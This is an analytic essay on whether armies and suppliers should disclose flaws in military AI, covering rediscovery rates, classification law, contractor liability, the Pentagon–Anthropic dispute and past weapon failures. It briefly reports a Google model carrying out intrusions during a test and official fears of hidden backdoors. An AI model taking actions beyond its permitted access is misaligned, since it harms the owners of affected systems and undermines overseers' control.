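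The two studies' results differ partly because they compared different groups of people. Ablon and Bogart compared a private collection with what the public found. They suggest that people who build exploits look for different vulnerabilities from people who intend to report them, and use different methods. Herr and colleagues compared people who report flaws with each other, and many of those people use similar tools. Their count also stops soon after the first report, because hardly anyone reports a flaw that already has a patch, so they think their figures are probably too low.

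Neither study measures how often an enemy finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, which is what a general most wants to know. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected in The Intercept (2017) that the RAND figures count flaws that somebody made public, whereas critics of government stockpiles worry about flaws that other states and criminals hold in secret. The study by Herr and colleagues also misses most of these secret flaws, because the people who find them do not file bug reports.

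Both studies cover conventional software, and the rediscovery rate for AI could be higher or lower. An enemy cannot easily query a model on a classified network, which should make rediscovery rarer. But the same flaw may exist in a commercial product, where the enemy or someone like the motorway operator could find it. Researchers measuring the rate would also have to decide when two findings count as the same flaw. Two reports about one line of code are clearly duplicates, but two different painted patterns that fool the same model might be one flaw or two.

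The longer a flaw stays in service, the more likely an outsider is to find it. If the RAND rate of 5.8 percent a year applied to a model and stayed constant, an outsider would have a 45 percent chance of finding a given flaw within ten years. The constant rate is a simplification, since Ablon and Bogart found that many rediscoveries happened in the first year. Still, an army that cannot repair a model has to keep the secret for much longer than a software company that can issue a patch within a month.

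Supporters of secrecy can reply that enemies differ in what they know and can do. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. A major power with its own AI laboratories may already know how to fool a vision model, and a militia with no engineers may be unable to use a technical paper about it. The group that benefits most is very large for a blind spot such as snow, which takes no technical skill to exploit.

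Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasons this way, the knowledge gets published whether or not it should be. They propose that each researcher instead ask what decision she would want the whole field to make.

### Whether he could use it before a repair

With ordinary software, defenders can often fix a flaw before attackers exploit it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and that the patch removes the vulnerability completely and spreads automatically over the internet. Attackers need time too, but in the RAND data the median time to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit was only 22 days.

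Door locks are a better comparison for learned models. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He said that no simple and completely effective countermeasure existed, short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the custom in computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a repair, but repairing this one would have meant replacing locks by hand all over the world.

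An army that cannot repair its model quickly is in the same position as the locksmiths, except that it can order units not to rely on vehicle labels in snow, perhaps on the day it hears of the problem. This weakens but does not refute the claim that the enemy would exploit the flaw before the army could respond. The order makes the aid less useful, some units may ignore it or never receive it, and an enemy who notices that strikes on vehicles stop whenever it snows may guess the reason.

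The enemy may also need time to exploit a disclosed flaw, since they still have to make a deceptive pattern work in the field. The risk that they exploit a flaw before the army can respond is therefore greatest when the attack needs no preparation. Where the army does need time, that is an argument for warning its units first and delaying publication, but only until they have a mitigation in place.

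### What people could do if they knew

An army that publishes the location of its minefields helps the enemy and learns nothing useful in return. Publicly disclosing many of the flaws in military AI systems would have much the same effect. If a model misidentifies heating-oil trucks with snow on their roofs, a driver who learns of the flaw cannot retrain the model, though he might clear the snow off his truck.

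An army usually knows more about its own minefields than any outsider does, but it often depends on suppliers to repair its AI, and the person who has seen the same problem before may work at a university. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a study by Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel on whether governments should publish information that terrorists could use, such as weaknesses in commercial nuclear power plants. The answer depended partly on whether the government could use openness to find and fix further weaknesses. A military buyer that relies on vendors to test their own products might gain a lot from outside help, if someone has the money and authority to act on it.

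Knowledge of a flaw can also help people who do not use the system. Hall and colleagues argue that publishing an attack, preferably with a way to reduce the harm, teaches other designers what to avoid. They also cite the security specialist Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly. Similarly, sharing a warning within a closed group only adds to the risk of a leak if nobody reads it.

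Ablon and Bogart suggest that the overlap they found may be small because software contains so many vulnerabilities that two searchers rarely find the same one. If so, removing one vulnerability protects users only modestly, since an attacker can look for another. The same may well be true of deceptive patterns, because an enemy who loses one can try to compute a new one. Snow, by contrast, is a single, specific condition, and a unit that knows about the problem can avoid every error snow causes.

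Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities does. Their main reason is that misuse of AI often exploits social habits that are hard to change. In one of their examples, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting familiar voices. An army can change its procedures more easily than a society can change its habits. Their conclusion therefore supports caution about publication, but it gives little reason to keep a flaw from the units that use the system.

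### What secrecy costs

An enemy who reads about a flaw can exploit it and kill people. Secrecy can also do harm, which is usually harder to see, but the US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo is a clear example. Before the Second World War, the Navy kept the torpedo's magnetic exploder so secret that it did not distribute the manual to submarine crews. In combat the torpedoes ran too deep and often exploded too early or not at all, and the Navy took until late 1943 to correct all the faults. It had missed them partly because it fired very few live torpedoes in tests, to save money, and partly because secrecy left fewer people in a position to notice.

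Hall and colleagues warn that reliance on obscurity can create a false sense of security. One reason is that the owner of a secret may not know when he has lost it. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, argued against Swire in 2004 that computer security differs from physical security because people notice if someone steals a chair but may not know that someone has broken into their computer. The theft of a secret about a model may be even harder to notice. If the enemy learns that a model fails to recognize fuel trucks in snow and starts to move them then, the unit using the model sees only empty roads, or a few more odd labels than usual.

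The best argument for secrecy is that an army can disclose a flaw later but cannot take back a disclosure. This is a good reason to tell only a small group at first. It is a weaker reason to tell nobody, because an undisclosed flaw can also cause irreversible harm, such as a strike on a truck that the system mislabelled.

### A calculation

A simple model shows how the four claims interact. Suppose an enemy finds the flaw without help with probability r. Telling a circle of people adds q to this probability, because someone may leak the information or the enemy may intercept it. The circle then mitigates the flaw in a share f of the systems at risk. If each unmitigated system suffers the same harm once the enemy knows the flaw, the expected harm is

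- r, if nobody is told
- (r + q)(1 − f), if the circle is told.

Telling the circle pays if (r + q)(1 − f) is less than r, which rearranges to

f > q / (r + q)

To use invented numbers, suppose the enemy has a 0.1 probability (r) of finding the flaw without any disclosure, and public release adds 0.4 (q). Publication then reduces the risk only if it leads to mitigation in more than 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent, of the systems. Sharing the flaw only within a closed circle of cleared engineers and operators might add just 0.05, in which case they would have to mitigate just over a third of the systems.

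The required share changes a lot with r:

| Chance that the enemy finds the flaw anyway (r) | Share a closed circle must mitigate (q = 0.05) | Share public release must mitigate (q = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 71% | 95% |
| 0.10 | 33% | 80% |
| 0.45 | 10% | 47% |

The last row uses the ten-year figure derived from the RAND rate. A flaw worth hiding for a few months may therefore be worth sharing if the system will stay in service for a decade.

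The formula compares telling a closed circle with telling nobody, which can make publication look better than it is. Suppose r is 0.1 and the circle has already mitigated 60 percent of the systems. The expected harm is then 0.15 × 0.4, or 0.06. Publication would reduce the harm further only if it raised the mitigated share above 88 percent. So once an army has warned its own units, the case for telling the public depends largely on the benefit to people the warning did not reach, such as allies or civilian users of the same model.

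The model's most serious omission is the harm a blind spot causes even when no enemy exploits it. Suppose the targeting aid's ordinary errors in snow cause an expected harm of 0.1 per system, on the same scale as before, and mitigation also prevents these errors. The condition becomes f > q/(r + q + 0.1). With r at 0.1, the required share falls from 80 to 67 percent for public release and from 33 to 20 percent for a closed circle. Secrecy is thus harder to justify for blind spots than for vulnerabilities that cause harm only when someone attacks.

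The calculation also ignores time, although a warning that arrives a month before a leak is worth far more than one that arrives a month after. It leaves out the cost of mitigation, the flaw's value as a weapon if the enemy's systems share it, and what engineers could learn from it for their next design. Nobody can measure r or q for a particular flaw with any confidence. The formula is mainly useful for finding out what two people disagree about. A general who wants secrecy and an engineer who does not may agree on the leak risk but disagree widely about how many units would act on a warning.

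### What American officials may classify

American presidents set the rules on classification by executive order. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) established three levels. Information is Top Secret if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, Secret if it could be expected to cause serious damage, and Confidential if it could be expected to cause lesser damage. A later president can amend or replace the order, so its exact wording may have changed by late 2026. The system it describes, in which designated officials make the original decision to classify, was still operating in August 2026.

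The order lets these officials classify the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems that relate to national security. They must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause. If they have significant doubt about the need to classify something, they should leave it unclassified. They may not use classification to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition.

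A flaw in a military AI system can easily be both dangerous and embarrassing. The ban on classifying information to avoid embarrassment concerns the official's purpose, so he may lawfully classify a test report that would humiliate his office if its release would also help an enemy. Outsiders can rarely tell why he classified it. The order encourages people with authorised access to challenge classifications they think improper, but an engineer without clearance cannot challenge the classification of a report she has not seen.

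The order applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. If Company A's engineer discovers the snow problem in A's commercial model, using A's own photographs, the order would not normally cover her finding. It would normally cover Company B's tests of the targeting aid under a Pentagon contract. Two descriptions of the same flaw can therefore have different legal status. Even an unclassified test report may not be public, because the government can mark it as controlled unclassified information, which officials may not freely release.

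The Pentagon says its classification system works badly. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot in which AI will help decide how sensitive information is, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). In his memo, Feinberg blames outdated procedures for incorrect classifications that confine important data to separate offices and slow innovation. A government notice in August described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

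The pilot is to begin on a small scale within six months. It will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the single authoritative reference for all of the department's original classification decisions, which so far only designated officials could make.

Better classification could help warnings about flaws reach the people who need them. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabelling and that over-classification can keep information from coalition partners. He also warned that AI could make mistakes faster than people, and that an adversary might get information through an ally with weak computer security.

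Reports about AI flaws may be especially hard for ACME to handle. Officials are banned from classifying a document to hide embarrassment, but their motive can seldom be found in the document itself. The Pentagon did not immediately say which models the pilot would use. If ACME relies on the same general-purpose model as a fielded system, a flaw in that model could affect how the department classifies reports about the flaw.

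### Secrecy between states

Governments also must decide what to let rivals know about their strengths. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) examine military capabilities that work only while they are secret. A state that reveals one may deter a rival, but the rival can then prepare a defence. Green and Long argue that the choice depends on how easily the rival could counter the capability and whether the state has others to replace it. Their evidence comes from Cold War nuclear competition.

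A way to fool an enemy's targeting model is a capability of this kind. It is probably fragile, since the enemy might defeat it by adding a thermal camera. By Green and Long's reasoning, a state with few alternatives would usually conceal it. Each side may then know more about the flaws in the other's AI than about the flaws in its own.

Secrecy about flaws could make war more likely. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that states may fight because each has private information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate it. Secrecy adds the danger that leaders will believe their own exaggerations. A defence minister who has seen a system's impressive demonstrations, but not its poor results in winter tests, may expect a quicker victory than his engineers would. He could avoid this mistake if the test results reached him, and they could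 still be kept from the enemy.

Some proposals would have states share information about incidents as a confidence-building measure, to make rivals less likely to misread each other. Horowitz and Scharre (2021), in *AI and International Stability*, suggest an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for close encounters and met regularly to discuss incidents. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, include incident sharing among several measures that workshop participants discussed.

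The case for sharing with allies resembles the case for sharing within a closed circle. An ally that uses the same targeting aid can mitigate the flaw in its own units, and the main risk is a leak from its networks. Telling a rival means informing the enemy directly, but it can still make sense if the rival has already seen the incident. Suppose an unmanned boat turns sharply towards a foreign warship because its software failed. The foreign navy knows what the boat did but not whether somebody ordered it. A prompt call saying that the boat malfunctioned might prevent retaliation, and the caller need not explain what caused the failure.

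The call would work only if the foreign navy believed it, and a state that had ordered the manoeuvre would have every reason to blame the software. Regular exchanges might help, since each side could compare earlier explanations with what it had observed. But the exchanges would also reveal something about how often a country's systems fail, which is one reason to expect states to report only incidents that the other side has witnessed.

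## Why companies keep flaws to themselves

The manager at Company A who hears about the snow problem has commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet, apart from any concern about helping the enemy. Publishing the flaw can show competitors how A trains its models, put off buyers and help someone sue. Some of these reasons discourage even a private warning to the Pentagon, while others matter only if the warning leaks.

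| Reason for silence | Discourages telling the customer? | Competitors? | The public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | A little | A lot | A lot |
| Lost sales | A lot before a sale or renewal | A lot | A lot |
| Liability | Often the reverse | Somewhat | A lot |
| Contract penalties | A lot | Hardly | Somewhat, since the customer will hear |
| Not having looked | There is nothing to tell | There is nothing to tell | There is nothing to tell |

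### Trade secrets and public records

A useful report on a flaw in a learned model often reveals how the company made the model. To explain the snow problem, A's engineer would have to say that the training data contain hardly any tankers in snow. A competitor could then buy winter footage and advertise a model that works all year.

A company can report a flaw to the Pentagon without revealing it to competitors only if the Pentagon keeps the report confidential. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone, including a competitor, ask a federal agency for its records. The act's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. When a company had been required to submit information, most courts before 2019 protected it only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm.

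The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It ruled against a South Dakota newspaper that had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

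A can therefore report the snow problem to the Pentagon and be fairly confident that a competitor will not get the report through FOIA, as long as A asks for confidentiality and keeps the information private elsewhere. The ruling also makes it harder for a journalist or the motorway operator to learn about the flaw from the government. Secrecy is still not certain, because the exemption may not cover the Pentagon's own winter tests, although officials may be able to classify those. A 2016 amendment also requires agencies to release even exempt information unless they foresee harm or another law forbids release, and courts have disagreed about what counts as harm to a company.

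Suppliers may also worry about what the Pentagon will do with their information. The department published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI in August 2025. But according to *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, in Business Law Today, its dispute with Anthropic soon afterwards showed that the department's strategy was "conflicted". Suppliers that can't predict which rights the department will demand have some reason to share less.

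### Lost sales, and what vendors tell public buyers

A company that admits a flaw before a sale may lose the sale to a competitor whose product has the same flaw but who does not disclose it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied what vendors tell public buyers on the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that American state and local governments in the GovAI Coalition put to vendors. The coalition keeps a public, searchable registry of completed forms.

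The researchers analysed 39 completed forms and spent about 20 hours interviewing nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the answers on the forms from 1 to 3, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Vendors did best at explaining what their tools were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. 22 forms got the lowest score for their answers about training data. One vendor disclosed only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

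Reporting on performance was no better. Twenty-one forms gave no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure of performance without a number. None of the results vendors reported came from a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not easily compare two products.

The interviews suggest two commercial reasons for this. Vendors often treated the form as advertising, since a future customer might see it before anything else about the product. They also feared that competitors would read it. One vendor, who ran a one-person company, said "Everything's FOIAed". Another did not want to describe its methods because "that's our edge". The *Argus Leader* ruling might not reassure them, because it interprets the federal law, and state and local governments have their own public-records laws.

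Some omissions were more innocent. Many vendors, like Company B, had built their products on another company's model and could not describe its training data because they had never seen it.

The study does not show how often vendors hide flaws they know about, because an empty box on the form may mean that the vendor never ran the test. The vendors interviewed all had 200 employees or fewer, sold software to local governments, and were filling in a voluntary, mostly public form. A defence contractor can instead send its customer a classified report, so the fear of competitors probably applies to defence more than the fear of public records does.

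Openness can also help a company win business. The same one-person vendor who complained about FOIA said that companies that share more get better opportunities from state and local government. An agency official described a vendor that answered as well as it could because it felt safe in the relationship and knew the questions were not a trap. A large customer can therefore get more candour by reacting well to bad news.

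### Liability and contract penalties

In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but drowned, and his father sued the manufacturer, partly because the escape hatch opened outwards against the pressure of the water. The case produced the government contractor defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court held that state law cannot make a supplier of military equipment liable for a design defect if

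- the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
- the equipment met them, and
- the supplier warned the government about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The Court said it added the third condition because, without it, a supplier that reported a danger might disrupt its contract, while one that kept quiet would face no liability. The condition gives Company B a good reason to tell the Pentagon about the snow problem, but no reason to tell the public. A public warning would add nothing to B's legal defence, and an injured person's lawyer could use it as evidence.

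The defence may not help Company A. The Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number, and said the government has no significant interest in which way their hatches open. A commercial model that A sells to everyone looks a lot like a stock helicopter. B has a better claim to the defence for its targeting aid if the Pentagon approved the design in detail, but nobody specifies individual weights, and it is unclear how precise a specification for a learned model would have to be.

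Companies also have less reason to worry about liability for weapons in combat than for an unmanned lorry on an American base. After a US Navy ship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a federal appeals court dismissed the families' claims against the makers of the ship's air-defence system in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Courts have since disagreed about how far this protection for contractors extends.

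Contract penalties discourage a company from telling its customer about a flaw. If B admits the flaw, it may have to repair the aid at its own expense, wait for payment or lose the contract. The False Claims Act pushes the other way, because a company that knowingly bills the government for something that falls short of the contract in an important way can owe three times the government's loss. But if the contract is too vague to mention winter, B may be able to stay silent about snow without breaching it.

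### The advantage of not looking

The *Boyle* defence requires suppliers to report only the dangers they know about, so a supplier that never tests its product in snow does not have to report the dangers such a test would have revealed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B's contract would bring in $20 million in profit and that reporting the flaw would create a 25 percent chance of losing the contract. If B finds the flaw and says nothing, it loses the *Boyle* defence and faces a 10 percent chance of paying $100 million in damages. If B never runs winter tests, it keeps both the contract and the defence.

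| What B does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Tests, finds the flaw and reports it | 25% × $20 million = $5 million |
| Tests, finds the flaw and says nothing | 10% × $100 million = $10 million |
| Does not test | $0 |

Under the law, B loses less in this example by reporting a known flaw than by hiding it, but it loses least by never looking for the flaw. That can change if the Pentagon runs its own tests and would cancel the contract if it found the flaw first. Not looking then costs B, on average, $20 million times the chance that the Pentagon tests in snow, and B does better to look once that chance exceeds 25 percent. This leaves out the cost of B's tests and the value of a better product. Still, it suggests that Hegseth may have weakened suppliers' reasons to test when he halved the staff of the Pentagon's main testing office.

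By July 2022, security specialists had noticed that companies may prefer not to learn of flaws in their AI systems. The observation came up at a workshop held that month by CSET and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center and written up by Musser and colleagues. It is an impression rather than a measurement, but the participants included staff from Microsoft and Nvidia and the head of testing at the Pentagon's AI office. Most participants endorsed a recommendation that policymakers go beyond writing standards and provide test beds or enable audits, which would give companies less control over whether anyone looks for flaws.

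The False Claims Act treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so B could not safely order its engineers to delete a folder of winter photographs unopened. It is much harder to punish a company for failing to consider winter at all. Some companies also limit what outsiders can say by putting confidentiality terms in their bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws. A's engineer could go over her manager's head to the Pentagon, and federal law gives contractors' employees some protection if they do, but she would have no results to report if nobody had run the test.

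### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon is such a large customer that its treatment of a supplier can change these incentives. Its dispute with Anthropic began over permitted uses of the company's model, but Anthropic defended its position partly by describing what the model could not do reliably.

Anthropic's side of the dispute is well documented because it won in a California court. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that using it for surveillance might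 collect more information about Americans than the user intended. In January he wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the company's designation as a supply chain risk.

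Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, set out its case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" that might have hidden biases or backdoors. He complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, and later explained that its leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to a restriction. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and accused the company of behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

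The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its two restrictions. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and misused the procurement law it relied on.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. A different court, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld this designation by two votes to one on 25 September, as reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority said that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design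 Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract. It did not think that Anthropic had bad intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, said that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

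Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. Meanwhile the Pentagon, which has already stopped using Claude, may forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The appeals ruling does not bar other agencies from buying it.

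The penalty is narrower than the one Hegseth first announced, which would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. In the California case, the Justice Department said that the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and even a fraction of that loss would concern another supplier's lawyers.

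### Memorandum 11

On 5 June, the president made part of the Pentagon's position general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the military and intelligence agencies to ensure, by contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system they depend on. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The same "assurance" clause requires the systems to be reliable and robust, and calls for rigorous testing.

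A separate clause directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The clause also covers subcontractors. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, such as for testing or for operations that need the product.

Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads the termination clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The clause does not mention such limits directly, and it does not penalise a company for reporting a flaw. Arguably, a supplier that hides a flaw is acting inconsistently with the assurance clause, since the agency cannot make a system reliable without knowing where it fails, but the memorandum does not state this. It defines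 "AI incident response" to include technical malfunctions but does not use the term elsewhere in its public sections, though a classified annex may use it.

The requirement for approval could slow repairs. If A retrains its model to recognise tankers in snow, the new version is a material modification, and A has to tell the government before the Pentagon's copy changes. A would then have to explain why the old version needed replacing. This is good for the customer but inconvenient for a supplier that wants to fix flaws quietly.

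### Whether candour has become riskier

There is direct evidence that public criticism contributed to the penalties against Anthropic. Michael said so in his memo, and Judge Lin found it was a substantial motive. Associations of government contractors told her their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies wrote that the measures threatened to chill professional debate. All of them sided with Anthropic, but the government did not dispute that such measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking.

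A company's statements about AI risk can also be used against it in court. At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In November a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's warnings about frontier AI to support the Pentagon, as Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. The government can cite even problems that a supplier has fixed. Its briefs in California repeatedly mentioned prompts that Claude had refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, although nothing in the record showed that the agency was dissatisfied with how Anthropic resolved the problem.

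The further claim that companies now hide flaws from the Pentagon because of the dispute is an inference, and no court record or study described here identifies a company that did so. Anthropic also went beyond reporting limits by refusing to permit two uses. A supplier could send the Pentagon the same warning about autonomous weapons and still accept "all lawful uses". Amodei's private emails about failure modes drew no threat of a designation for more than two months, and Judge Lin found that the threat came only after the dispute had become public.

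In practice, warnings and restrictions are harder to tell apart. If a model is not reliable enough to choose targets on its own, forbidding that use is an obvious safeguard, but a supplier that proposes it in a contract now has to wonder how the Pentagon will react. A cautious lawyer would probably advise the company to put the warning in a private letter, which also preserves the *Boyle* defence, and let the customer decide. So the dispute has probably made it riskier for companies to speak publicly about flaws, and even riskier to propose restrictions on use. The case that it has discouraged private reports of flaws is much weaker.

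In a newer order, issued on 20 November, the president told federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency at once if Congress asks about their communications with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring, contractors must also withhold from Congress any communications that the White House or the agency decides are protected by executive privilege. A supplier that wrote to warn the Pentagon about a flaw could therefore be told not to show the letter to a congressional committee.

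### How long companies take to speak

Two civilian cases from 2026 show how difficult it is to measure companies' reluctance to disclose flaws. Google confirmed in September that one of its models had carried out intrusions during a test in May, three to five months after the event, depending on the exact dates. OpenAI's notice to Australia about a breach in June is not directly comparable, because it went to a country with an interest in the matter, and a company may tell a government long before or after it tells the public.

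Measuring a disclosure delay from the day of the event overstates how long a company knew and kept quiet. Staff first have to notice what the model did, then work out which systems it affected. They may warn the owners of those systems before saying anything in public. Only the time after the company understood the problem reflects a choice to stay silent, and outsiders seldom know when the company reached that understanding.

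Even an innocent delay in reporting a flaw matters to a customer that has to adopt new models within 30 days, as the Pentagon does. If a serious flaw appeared in testing on the day of release and the supplier took three months to report it, military units could already have been using the model for two months.

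## How failures of military AI become public today

Armed forces and their suppliers have reasons to keep flaws quiet, but some failures become public, usually because of a visible event, such as the loss of an aircraft, or because an insider talks to a journalist. The Pentagon's test office also used to publish an annual report on which weapons worked badly, whether or not anyone had died. In July 2026 it withdrew 25 years of these reports from public view.

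### Four failures

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy fighter, killing its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry in May 2004. The Patriot's software sorted radar tracks by fixed rules, not a learned model, and these rules classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The rules covered such missiles from all over the world, so they were far too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed as well, and the battery lacked the communications links through which other units might have corrected the error.

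The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, released only a summary of its own study in January 2005. It found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that operators were trained to trust its software. People inside the military knew about one of the causes before the war, because the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had performed badly in many exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The public heard of the British deaths almost at once, but waited 14 months for the British explanation and 22 months for the board's. Britain could investigate because it had lost its own aircraft and crew, while an Iraqi family hit by the same kind of error would have had no comparable inquiry.

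In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal described several failures in American tests of Anduril's systems, none of which killed anyone. That May, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software had failed in an exercise off California, and sailors warned afterwards that such problems could lead to deaths. The Navy and Anduril knew about the boat failures for roughly six months before the Journal reported them. In the summer of 2025, Anduril's unmanned jet, Fury, suffered engine damage in a ground test, and in August a test of the company's Anvil counter-drone system started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.

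Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons and that it tests in order to find them. That reasonably defends a failed test, but not keeping the result from other users of the software. It is also unclear how many of these failures involved AI, since an engine can break or a fire can start without any model making a mistake. The Journal added that Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed targets. Toh and Ayoub write that fairly basic jamming easily foiled autonomous drones from American start-ups in Ukraine, so the weak point may have been the radio link.

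An error in a document leaves less visible evidence. In 2026 an AI-assisted report wrongly flagged a Chinese vessel. Such a mistake can easily stay inside the office that made it, because the ship isn't damaged and the crew may never learn they were suspected. The public hears of it only if someone who knows about the report discloses it. Even then, the label "AI-assisted" does not establish that the model made the error, since a person may have given it bad data or misread its output.

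The strike on the school in Minab was impossible to hide, but AI's part in it is unproven. Claude's work on target lists early in the war does not show that the school was on one of them, or that a model rather than an old map or a tired analyst was to blame. To settle the matter, an investigator would need to know

- when the building entered a target list, and on what evidence,
- whether a model proposed it, ranked it or summarised the evidence about it,
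- what the person who approved the strike saw and had time to check.

Any records that answer these questions are presumably on classified networks, out of reach of both the public and Anthropic.

These cases are little help in estimating how many failures stay hidden, because only failures that become public can be studied this way. They do suggest which kinds are likely to stay hidden. A model that misses a third of the tanks in snow causes no crash or fire, and perhaps no complaint. For that flaw to become public, somebody has to test the model in snow and publish the result.

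### An office that Congress created to publish bad news

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, partly because soldiers and Marines in Vietnam had died holding jammed M16 rifles that the military had rushed to them despite known problems. The Senate voted for it by 91 to 5, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The director oversees realistic tests of major weapons and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. According to Military Times, Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle.

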